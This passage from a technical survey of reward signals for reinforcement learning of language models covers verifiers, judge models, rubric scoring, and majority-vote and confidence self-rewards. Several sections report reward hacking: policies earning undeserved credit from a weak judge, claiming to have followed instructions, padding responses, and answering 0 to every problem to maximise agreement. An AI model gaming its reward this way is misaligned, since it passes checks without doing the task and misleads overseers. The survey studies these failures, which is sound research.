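| general-verifier | 82.7% | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 30.5% | 31.8% |

The choice of verifier made little difference on DeepScaleR, where most answers are numbers. On Principia it decided whether training worked at all.

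Math-Verify's 6.0% accuracy is measured only on answers where it disagreed with o3, so it doesn't reflect general accuracy; in this test, Math-Verify is right exactly when o3 is wrong. Math-Verify both accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones. Of the 168 answers, it accepted 93, of which 88 were wrong, so its near-perfect precision on simpler answers doesn't extend to these.

The result for general-verifier is the most surprising, because the same model improved training in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage. That goes a little further than their evidence, since they don't report whether the policy learned to exploit general-verifier or received too many misleading rewards. The kind of error may matter. About one in six of the disputed answers that general-verifier accepted was wrong, compared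 with one in 35 for GPT-OSS-120B.

GPT-OSS-120B also had an advantage because it had generated the Principia problems and their reference answers, keeping an answer only if at least five of its eight attempts agreed. A verifier may interpret its own answers more easily. But accuracy also improved on problems written by people. On the 2024 AIME, it rose from 12.5% to 22.7% with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier and fell to 5.5% with Math-Verify.

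### Judges that reason before scoring

Without a reference answer, the grader also has to decide what makes a response good. A generative reward model does this in writing and gives its score at the end. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, describe DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter model of this kind that works in three steps:

1. It reads the request and one or more responses, and writes principles for judging them. For the explanation of the cyclist's average speed, these might be correctness, clarity and suitability for a beginner.
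2. It writes a critique of each response based on those principles.
3. It gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10, which a program extracts.

Good principles help a model judge more accurately, but a model doesn't automatically write good ones. In a preliminary test, principles that GPT-4o wrote for itself didn't make its judgments more accurate. Accuracy improved when Liu and colleagues kept only the principles that had led to correct judgments.

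They therefore trained DeepSeek-GRM to write better ones. They first trained it to imitate sampled judgments whose scores agreed with known preferences, leaving out comparisons it always got right. They then trained it with GRPO, using a rule-based reward. When it compared several responses, it received +1 if it gave its highest score to the response labeled best, and −1 otherwise.

A scalar reward model always gives the same response the same score, so running it again adds nothing. DeepSeek-GRM can write different principles each time, which makes repeated sampling useful. The final score of response $i$ is the sum over $k$ samples:

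$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

Suppose three samples score two explanations 7 and 7, then 8 and 6, then 6 and 7. The first sample is a tie and the other two disagree, but the totals of 21 and 20 favor the first explanation. Liu and colleagues also trained a scalar model, the meta reward model, to predict which samples contain sound judgments. With 32 samples, they drop the half that this model rates lower and add up the scores from the rest.

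On four benchmarks that test whether a reward model picks the better response, DeepSeek-GRM's average accuracy rose from 67.9% with one sample to 71.0% with 32, and to 72.8% with 32 samples and the meta reward model. But on the benchmark where correctness can be checked, it reached only 63.2% even with 32 samples and the meta reward model, while a scalar model of the same size scored 66.7%. Liu and colleagues didn't use DeepSeek-GRM to train a policy, so these results don't show how well it would work as a reward in training.

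*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus random noise. Averaging repeated samples of the score reduces the noise but leaves the bias, such as a preference for long responses, and a policy can learn to exploit that bias.

A judge model can write out its reasoning and still give a score that doesn't follow from it. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that writes its own criteria, compares two responses on each one and then picks a winner. Rewarding only the final choice raised its accuracy at picking the winner from 72.8% to 74.9%, but lowered its accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. The judge had learned to pick a winner and then adjust its verdicts on the criteria to support that choice.

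To correct this, Chen and colleagues trained a separate model to compare two responses on a single criterion, without seeing the other verdicts or the final choice. They rewarded the judge for agreeing with this model and also used high-quality rubrics to guide the judge's criteria during training. Accuracy rose to 76.7% on the final choice and 65.8% on individual criteria. Accuracy on individual criteria matters for rubric rewards because they are built from those verdicts.

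### Turning a rubric into one number

Take the task of explaining the cyclist's average speed to a student, with three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that the average speed is 24 km/h | 5 |
| Explains that the cyclist spends more time at the slower speed | 3 |
| Uses the travel times of 2 and 3 hours | 2 |

The judge gives each criterion a verdict $s_i$ of 1 or 0. In the method that *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls explicit aggregation, a program then computes the share of the total weight that the response earned:

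$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A response that meets the first two criteria gets (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8. With implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score, so the exact weight it gave each criterion is unknown.

A weighted sum lets easy criteria make up for a missed important one, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls compensation. A response that gives the wrong speed, 25 km/h, but meets the other two criteria gets 0.5. A response that states the right speed and explains nothing also gets 0.5, so GRPO treats the two as equally good. Giving the first two criteria a joint weight of 8, earned only when both are met, would lower the wrong response to 0.2, but it would also lower the bare correct answer to 0.

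Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, separate hard rules from graded principles. A response earns one point for each hard rule it meets, plus its average score on the principles (0 to 100) divided by 101. The principles' contribution is less than 1, so a high score on them cannot make up for a broken hard rule. If stating 24 km/h is the only hard rule, the bare correct answer gets at least 1 and the wrong explanation gets less than 1. But when there are several hard rules, meeting one can make up for breaking another.

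Rubrics can also include penalties, such as a weight of −2 for a false statement. One common formula subtracts the penalties from the credit earned, divides by the total positive weight and sets any negative result to 0. Another gives credit for each fault the response avoids and divides by the total of all weights, ignoring their signs. For a given rubric, the two rewards differ only by an offset and a scale, which GRPO cancels, unless a response's penalties outweigh its credits. In that case, the first formula gives 0 regardless of how many more faults the response has.

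If the judge gives graded scores instead of 0 or 1, the weights assigned to the criteria may not match their actual influence on the reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge can correctly score good responses above bad ones on every criterion, but by different amounts. Suppose it gives good responses 0.9 and bad ones 0.1 on one criterion, but 0.6 and 0.4 on another. With equal weights, the first criterion has four times as much influence on the reward.

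### Judge errors

A judge error is a wrong verdict on a criterion, such as credit for an explanation of travel times that the response doesn't contain. A rubric error is a flaw in the criteria or their weights, which makes the reward misleading even when every verdict is right. Either error can go unnoticed while the reward rises, and the two need different remedies.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed experiments to separate the effects of the judge from those of the rubric. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In each run, one judge supplied the reward, either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and weak, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but its verdicts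 did not affect training. Any gap between the training judge's scores and the panel's therefore came from differences in judging, not from the rubric.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, so the true error rates may be higher.

| Training judge | Wrong share of new credits, medical | Wrong share of new credits, science |
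|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, only about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts gave credit that the panel's majority rejected. That figure covers all criteria on ordinary responses, while the table covers only credit the policy had recently gained. By the end of training, the policy was mostly learning to get undeserved credit from GPT-4o-mini. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the medical questions.

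The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with GPT-OSS-120B the score kept rising until the end of training.

Both judges gave full credit to responses that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the responses didn't make, and accepted related points in place of the required ones. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as the other judge, but in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that rubric judges share these weaknesses and that a stronger judge reduces them.

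Running the panel at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write what the rubric asks for without being shown it. Over each run, it closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

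Judges can avoid many errors by running a program when it can check the criterion. Liu and Wang describe a request for a response containing the letter p at least 15 times. One response had 16 and another had 13, and a judge that relied on reading kept preferring the one with 13. Their own judge, ReVeR, ran a short program to count the letters and chose correctly every time.

The difference also affected training. Training with the most accurate reading-based judge in their comparison greatly improved the policy's score on a general chat benchmark but lowered its average accuracy on checkable instructions from 77.0% to 73.8%. Of its 541 responses, 56 contained an explicit claim to have followed the instructions, compared with 1 before training. A less accurate reading-based judge didn't cause this decline, so accuracy on fixed comparisons was again a poor predictor of how a grader would behave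 in training.

### Rubric errors

Even a perfect judge can't penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example in which a language model wrote a rubric that checked only whether a response named the right capital. A response that named the right capital but contained a factual error elsewhere received full reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, where judge errors were relatively rare. They asked the panel of three models to compare the policy's responses before and after training. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it did not. Ratings on seven-point scales, also made without the rubric, rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

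The rubrics help explain why. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on whether statements were true or whether the response avoided something unwanted. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. Its responses became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

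A better training judge reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. In the medical runs, overall quality, judged without the rubric, fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. Judge errors account for much of the decline, but GPT-OSS-120B also rewarded the policy for following an incomplete rubric.

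The panel's judgments without a rubric are not a ground truth for quality, since a doctor might value completeness more than the panel did. Mahmoud and colleagues also didn't change the rubrics and retrain, so the link between the types of criteria and the decline is only a correlation. A rising HealthBench score doesn't settle the question, because most of the benchmark's weight is also on criteria that reward inclusion, and the score may partly reflect the same bias.

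Adding criteria for accuracy, relevance and length is the obvious fix, but Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this is hard to do completely, because a rubric writer can list the facts a response should contain but not all the ways it could mislead. A criterion such as "contains no false statements" covers more of these ways but requires the judge to check every claim, which makes judge errors more likely.

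*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes a fixed rubric harder to exploit by scoring all rollouts for a prompt on the same random subset of the rubric's criteria. The policy can no longer rely on a template that satisfies the full list. But the method doesn't add missing criteria, so a response that names the right capital but gets another fact wrong would still go unpenalized for the error if no criterion covers it.

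## Rewards from a model's own agreement and confidence

Reference answers, preference labels and rubrics all come from outside the policy, and someone has to produce them. Rewards based on agreement among the policy's own answers, or on its confidence in them, need only questions. They depend on the assumption that the answers the policy gives most often, or most confidently, are usually right.

### Voting on the answer

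Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, test-time reinforcement learning. The policy writes $N$ responses to a question, a program extracts their final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$, and the most frequent answer becomes the label $\hat{a}$. Each response gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

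The rest is ordinary GRPO, with $\hat{a}$ in place of the reference answer. Zuo and colleagues used 64 responses for each vote and trained on 32 of them. "Test-time" means that the policy trained on the benchmark questions themselves, without seeing the answers.

Numerical answers are easy to compare, but two correct programs or essays rarely match. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that many general tasks have no suitable rule for comparing answers. A vote also ignores how the losing answers were distributed, and *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the correct answer to a complex problem may be among them.

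### Mostly right rewards from a wrong label

A wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose the true answer is 5 and eight rollouts answer 7, 7, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. Because 7 is the most common answer, voting makes it the label. The two rollouts that answered 7 get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. With the true answer as the label, all eight would get 0, so six of the eight rewards are correct.

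Zuo and colleagues measured the gap between label accuracy and reward accuracy in a real run. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were.

The second figure is less reassuring than it looks. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was correct in 12.9% of its attempts at 2024 AIME problems. At that accuracy, a reward of 0 for every response would be right 87% of the time, but the policy would learn nothing from it. In the example with eight rollouts, the true rewards are also all 0 and produce no update. The vote does produce an update, with an advantage of +1.73 for each 7 and −0.58 for each of the other answers. This may help by discouraging the six other wrong answers, but it also encourages the wrong answer 7.

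The rewards are mostly right in this example because the wrong answers are scattered. In the cyclist group, where five of the eight rollouts made the same mistake, the vote rewards those five but not the two correct ones, so only one of the eight rewards is right. Answers also tend to become less scattered during training, because each vote makes the winning answer more likely. Once all eight rollouts answer 7, every reward is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and proposes using tools to check the answers before the vote.

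### Gains on the test questions

Despite this risk, majority voting produced large gains for many models:

| Model | 2024 AIME, before and after | MATH-500, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 1.3% → 3.3% | 52.4% → 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7% → 69.2% | 89.6% → 90.9% |

Some scores fell, with Mistral-Nemo dropping from 0.8% to 0% on the AIME and Qwen2.5-Math-7B losing 1.4 points on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same method as a baseline and also found large gains on MATH-500, from 64.0% to 85.0% for Qwen3-4B and from 40.8% to 51.0% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

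These numbers measure how well a policy can adapt to a fixed set of questions. The AIME has only 30 questions, and Zuo and colleagues trained on them for 80 episodes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved substantially on benchmarks it had not trained on, so the policy did more than settle on answers to particular questions.

Training also raised accuracy above that of the original majority vote. Before training, a majority vote among 64 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of MATH-500. After training, single responses were right on 83.4%. If the policy had only learned to give its original majority answers, its accuracy would have stopped at 66.4%, so some wrong majorities must have turned into right ones during training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes such gains to learning across problems, since the effects of wrong votes can largely cancel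 within a batch.

### Rewarding confidence

Confidence rewards replace the vote with a measure of how sure the policy is while it writes. INTUITOR, a method from 2025, uses self-certainty. Let the response have $T$ tokens and the vocabulary $V$ tokens, and let $p_t(v)$ be the policy's probability for token $v$ at position $t$. The reward is then

$$r_{\text{certainty}} = -\frac{1}{TV} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v=1}^{V} \log\big(V\, p_t(v)\big)$$

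This is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution, which gives every token the probability $1/V$, and the policy's probabilities for the next token. Another method, RENT, rewards low entropy:

$$r_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty about the next token and is 0 when the policy is certain. For a vocabulary of only four tokens, the two rewards at a single position would be:

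| Next-token probabilities | Self-certainty | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.59 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | −0.17 |

Negative entropy and self-certainty both rise as the policy concentrates probability on one token. Negative entropy can't exceed 0, but self-certainty has no upper limit because it keeps growing as the unlikely tokens become even less likely. Neither reward requires a program to extract or compare answers, so both can score code or essays. However, neither treats the answer differently from the rest of the response, and a policy can be just as confident in a routine sentence as in a correct deduction.

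Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, compared these methods with answer matching. They trained four models on the harder problems in the MATH collection and averaged the accuracy over seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science:

| Model | Before training | Answer matching | Majority vote | INTUITOR | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.4% | 47.3% | 45.6% | 44.9% |
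| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 57.9% | 54.9% | 56.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7% | 43.0% | 43.1% | 39.7% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7% | 47.1% | 46.1% | 44.8% | 44.7% |

Majority voting improved all four models and did about as well as answer matching on the two smaller ones. The confidence rewards improved the Qwen models by 2.8 to 6.3 points but had almost no effect on the Llama models.

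The programming results differ between the families in the same way. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, all three self-rewards raised the Qwen models' scores by 0.8 to 4.2 points, even though the training problems were all mathematical. None of them improved either Llama model. Answer matching changed the smaller Llama model's score by only 0.1 points and lowered the larger one's by 1.6, so the weakness isn't specific to self-reward. The Qwen models seem to have had programming ability that almost any of these rewards could bring out.

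### How training collapses

Longer training often reverses the gains. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems with majority-vote rewards and compared it with a run that used true rewards. At first, majority voting did as well or better on three sets of contest problems. Then accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 80% to 48% in roughly 260 steps. In another study they cite, rollout accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

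He et al. tried to prevent the collapse by tuning the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts. Some choices delayed it considerably, but even with the most stable settings it occurred after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

How a policy fails depends on the reward. In a comparison of five rewards by He and colleagues, majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated most slowly. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Two rewards that average confidence over the tokens made responses too long, because the policy learned to pad them with repeated phrases, whose tokens it could predict with high confidence. In the runs Yang and colleagues describe, INTUITOR and RENT also led Qwen2.5-7B to write excessively long responses.

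In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the policy began to exploit a self-certainty reward near step 100, even though a frozen copy of the policy computed the reward to keep its scale fixed. When the current policy computed the reward instead, training lasted through all 150 steps, but this version also collapsed in longer runs in other work.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with a majority-vote reward. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, the policy had learned to hack the reward by answering 0 to every problem.

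The paper shows two of the policy's responses. One problem is to find how much sucrose to add to 100 g of water for a given concentration, and the reasoning reaches the correct answer, 68.4 g. The other is to find the maximum speed of a wheel, and the reasoning reaches the correct expression. Both responses then give 0 as the final answer. All the rollouts agreed, so each got the full reward. The policy could still solve these problems, but it had learned to give a fixed answer because that produces agreement more reliably than solving them does.

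GRPO can't easily undo such a collapse, because groups with identical rewards produce no update. In this setup, only a weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$) pulled the policy back toward the original model.

Training on small sets is less prone to collapse. He and colleagues found that training on a small, specialized set avoided collapse even when all the initial majority answers were wrong. They attribute this to smaller, more local changes to the policy. This helps explain why Zuo and colleagues found gains rather than collapse on benchmarks of 30 to 500 questions. It also makes those gains poor evidence for using votes to train on large collections of unlabeled problems, where doing without reference answers would matter most.

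Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which three models trained with self-generated rewards could no longer solve 21.6% of the problems and could newly solve only 0.7%, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose. Voting could easily have this effect, because it makes a policy more consistent on problems it usually gets right, which raises the average, but removes the occasional correct answers on problems it usually gets wrong.

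### The one-half threshold

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field lacks a formal framework for predicting when self-generated labels are reliable. Yang and colleagues analyze a simplified case that shows the basic tendency. They consider one problem with two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and let $p$ be the probability that a rollout is right. If $C$ of the $K$ rollouts are right, $p$ changes at the average rate

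$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\, p(1-p)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{sign}\left(C - \frac{K}{2}\right) \frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible groups of rollouts. The sign is positive when the right answer wins the vote and negative when it loses. The square root divided by $K$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, so a unanimous group contributes nothing.

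With three rollouts, only two outcomes matter. The vote is right by two to one with probability $3p^2(1-p)$, or wrong by two to one with probability $3p(1-p)^2$. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}/3$ in both cases, so the equation simplifies to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \sqrt{2}\,\eta\, p^2(1-p)^2(2p-1)$$

The last factor determines whether accuracy rises or falls. A policy that is right 60% of the time improves, and one that is right 40% of the time gets worse at the same speed. Yang and colleagues prove that, for any odd group size of at least three, accuracy goes to 1 if it starts above one half and to 0 if it starts below.

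The proof assumes independent rollouts, tiny updates that follow their average, and no clipping or KL penalty. Two further assumptions limit how far the result applies to real training. The proof treats each problem in isolation, although real updates also affect other problems, and it combines all the wrong answers into one. On problems with open answers, the right answer has to beat only the most popular wrong answer. If a policy is right 30% of the time and no single wrong answer gets more than 10%, the right answer usually wins the vote in a large group, even though $p$ is well below one half. The one-half threshold fits yes-or-no questions and problems with one tempting mistake, such as averaging the cyclist's two speeds.

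Yang and colleagues propose training two models at once and using each one's majority answer to grade the other. In the same simplified setting, with equal learning rates, both models end up right if their initial accuracies add up to more than 1. A model that is right 20% of the time would get worse if trained alone, but a partner that is right 90% of the time can correct it. If the partner is right only 70% of the time, the sum is 0.9 and both models end up wrong, even though the partner would have succeeded if trained alone.

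In experiments, pairing models from different families and rephrasing the questions for one of them gave average scores 0.8 to 2.0 points higher than the best method that used a single model's own outputs. The paired models also stayed stable in long runs where ordinary voting collapsed, and finished about 22 points higher on MATH-500.

### Sharpening what the model already favors

He and colleagues describe the same tendency for problems with many possible answers. Suppose the winning answer currently has a share $p$ of the policy's probability, and training uses a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ relative to the current policy. The best policy for that fixed vote gives the winning answer the share

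$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}$$

If $\beta$ is 1, an answer that starts with 62.5% of the probability rises to 82% after one round and 92% after two. Actual training steps cover only part of that distance. If the majority answer never changes and every update increases its probability, the policy eventually gives that answer every time. He et al. call this sharpening and extend the analysis to confidence rewards. Training succeeds if the model's initial preference is correct and reinforces the error if that preference is wrong.

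In one test, researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 mathematics problems with a confidence reward. For 22 problems, training only increased the model's confidence in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. For the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

The assumption that the winner never changes is the weak point of the theory, because it rules out learning from other problems. The improvement from 66.4% to 83.4% on MATH-500 suggests that such learning happens. He and colleagues found an example when they trained copies of the model on six problems where the highest-reward rollout was usually wrong. The answers to two unseen problems still changed from wrong to right. On both, the model's most confident rollouts were usually right, so a general increase in confidence was enough to produce the correct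 answers.

### Why the starting model matters

If self-reward amplifies existing preferences, it should work best when earlier training has made those preferences reliable. Rahman and colleagues tested this with Qwen and Llama models on mathematics and science problems. Some of the Qwen models had been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, and only these improved and stayed stable with majority voting as the reward. The others failed or improved briefly before collapsing. Self-certainty eventually caused collapse in every setting. The mathematics-trained Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters collapsed after about 200 steps.

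Rahman and colleagues suggest that reasoning faithfulness explains much of the difference. They call a response faithful if its reasoning supports its final answer, whether or not that answer is right, and they had a language model judge this. On mathematics problems, the Llama model often gave correct answers that its reasoning did not justify. When they trained models from both families with true rewards on only eight problems, the Llama model reached nearly its maximum reward after 55 steps, compared with 302 for the mathematics-trained Qwen model. But the Llama model had mostly memorized the answers, and its accuracy on MATH-500 had by then risen by only 10.8 points, compared with 29.7 for the Qwen model.

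The Llama model stopped improving early even though its responses were more varied than the Qwen models'. Much of that variety came from reasoning that didn't support the answer. Faithfulness could matter for voting because the reward applies to every token in a response, including the reasoning. Rewarding a correct vote reinforces a method that may work on other problems if the reasoning led to the answer, but otherwise it mainly reinforces the answer.

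To test this more directly, Rahman and colleagues changed the Llama model before reinforcement learning. They trained some copies of its base version on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned copies with and without this training on about 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning or only the final solutions. Reinforcement learning with majority-vote rewards improved the models fine-tuned on full reasoning, especially those also trained on the mathematical text. It didn't work for models fine-tuned on solutions alone, even those with the extra training.

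This is stronger evidence than the comparison between families because the underlying model was the same. But faithfulness may not have been the cause, since learning from long, correct reasoning also teaches mathematics. Rahman and colleagues kept only reasoning that led to a correct final answer, so the method still needed trusted answers at an earlier stage, which qualifies the claim that self-reward works without labels.

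Rahman and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse when trained with majority voting, but other studies found that it improved. Zuo and colleagues raised its score on MATH-500 from 43.9% to 61.6%, though they trained on the test questions. Yang and colleagues raised it from 43.8% to 50.2% after training on other problems.

The choice of training problems may explain part of this disagreement. Rahman and colleagues selected problems evenly from those that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. The model was therefore wrong more often than right on almost half of them, which makes a wrong majority more likely. They also trained on a smaller set of 1,024 problems, which the policy saw many times. The results therefore show that voting is less dependable on Llama models, but not that it always fails there.

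### Gains from random rewards

A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the reward contained useful information. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, while true rewards improved it by 29.1. Random rewards don't depend on the quality of a response, so on average they shouldn't favor correct answers. The improvement mostly disappeared on the newer 2025 AIME. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

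Rahman and colleagues similarly found that the Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70% of the training problems were labeled with the model's own most common wrong answer. Llama's results got worse once half of the labels were wrong. Researchers disagree about why Qwen models can improve with such poor rewards, and the answer affects how much weight to give the gains from self-reward.

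Clipping may cause random rewards to consistently favor tokens that are already likely. With the usual 20% limit on changes to a token's probability, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit, but the incentive to lower it stops at 0.72. A token with a low probability meets the limit in both directions. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasoned through problems by writing code, and the researchers who found the effect argue that clipping strengthened this useful habit. If they are right, a self-reward can produce the same improvement whether or not its votes are correct. Only improvement beyond what random rewards achieve in the same setup would then be evidence that the votes helped.

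Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test questions appeared in the model's earlier training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with only 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training might then help the model recall answers instead of working them out. On a benchmark without contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. This casts doubt on the most impressive self-reward results, because a vote can select a memorized answer without any better reasoning. Zuo and colleagues report gains of 37 points on MATH-500 and 27 points on the 2024 AIME with this same Qwen model. Llama-3.1-8B's 15-point gain on MATH-500 is harder to explain by contamination.

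A third group of researchers argues that the gains depend on the strength of the model. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal, and they report gains from random rewards on models outside the Qwen family. On this view, a strong model may improve even when the reward carries almost no information, and the gains aren't specific to Qwen or to leaked questions. Self-reward should then appear to work better on stronger models, even if its labels are no more accurate.

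Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The problem extends well beyond self-reward, as 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

The comparison by Yang and colleagues gives some reason to trust votes more than confidence. The confidence-based methods INTUITOR and RENT clearly improved Qwen but barely improved Llama, which is the pattern seen with random rewards. Majority voting also improved the two Llama models, by 4.4 and 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 and 2.4 for answer matching. However, the comparison didn't include a run with random rewards, so it can't show how much of these gains came from the votes or confidence scores themselves.

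## Which reward errors harm training

Rule checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, model graders mostly err by accepting wrong ones, and a majority vote errs whenever the most common answer is wrong. The simplest way to compare these errors is to combine the false-positive and false-negative rates into one number.

### A scale for random errors

Let $\rho^+$ be the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate. A correct response earns 1 unless the grader rejects it, so its average reward is $1-\rho^-$. A wrong response earns $\rho^+$ on average. The difference between the two is

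$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses at a higher rate than correct ones.

If the policy is right with probability $s$, the average reward is $\rho^+ + Js$. Subtracting this average gives correct responses an average advantage of $J(1-s)$ and wrong ones $-Js$. With a perfect grader, these would be $1-s$ and $-s$, so random errors shrink both advantages by a factor of $J$.

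Gupta and Joshi cite error rates on MATH-500 for a rule checker and a model verifier. The last two columns apply them to the cyclist problem, where a quarter of the rollouts are right:

| Grader | False positives | False negatives | J | Average advantage, correct | Average advantage, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Rule checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | +0.67 | −0.22 |
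| Model verifier | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | +0.38 | −0.13 |

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, which the errors change too. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a gap of $J/\sigma$ between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses. For the cyclist problem, the gap is 2.31 with a perfect grader, 2.15 with the rule checker and 1.01 with the model verifier.

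Because of this division, two graders with the same $J$ can differ in how well they train the policy. Suppose two graders each have a $J$ of 0.3, but one makes only false negatives and the other makes only false positives. If the policy is right a quarter of the time, the gap is 1.14 for the first grader and 0.72 for the second. False positives therefore do more harm on problems that the policy usually fails. An experiment by Rad and colleagues is consistent with this. According to Gupta and Joshi, at a $J$ of 0.3 the policy reached 16.0% accuracy when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors.

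Rad and colleagues also describe how the share of wrong responses, $w$, changes during training:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

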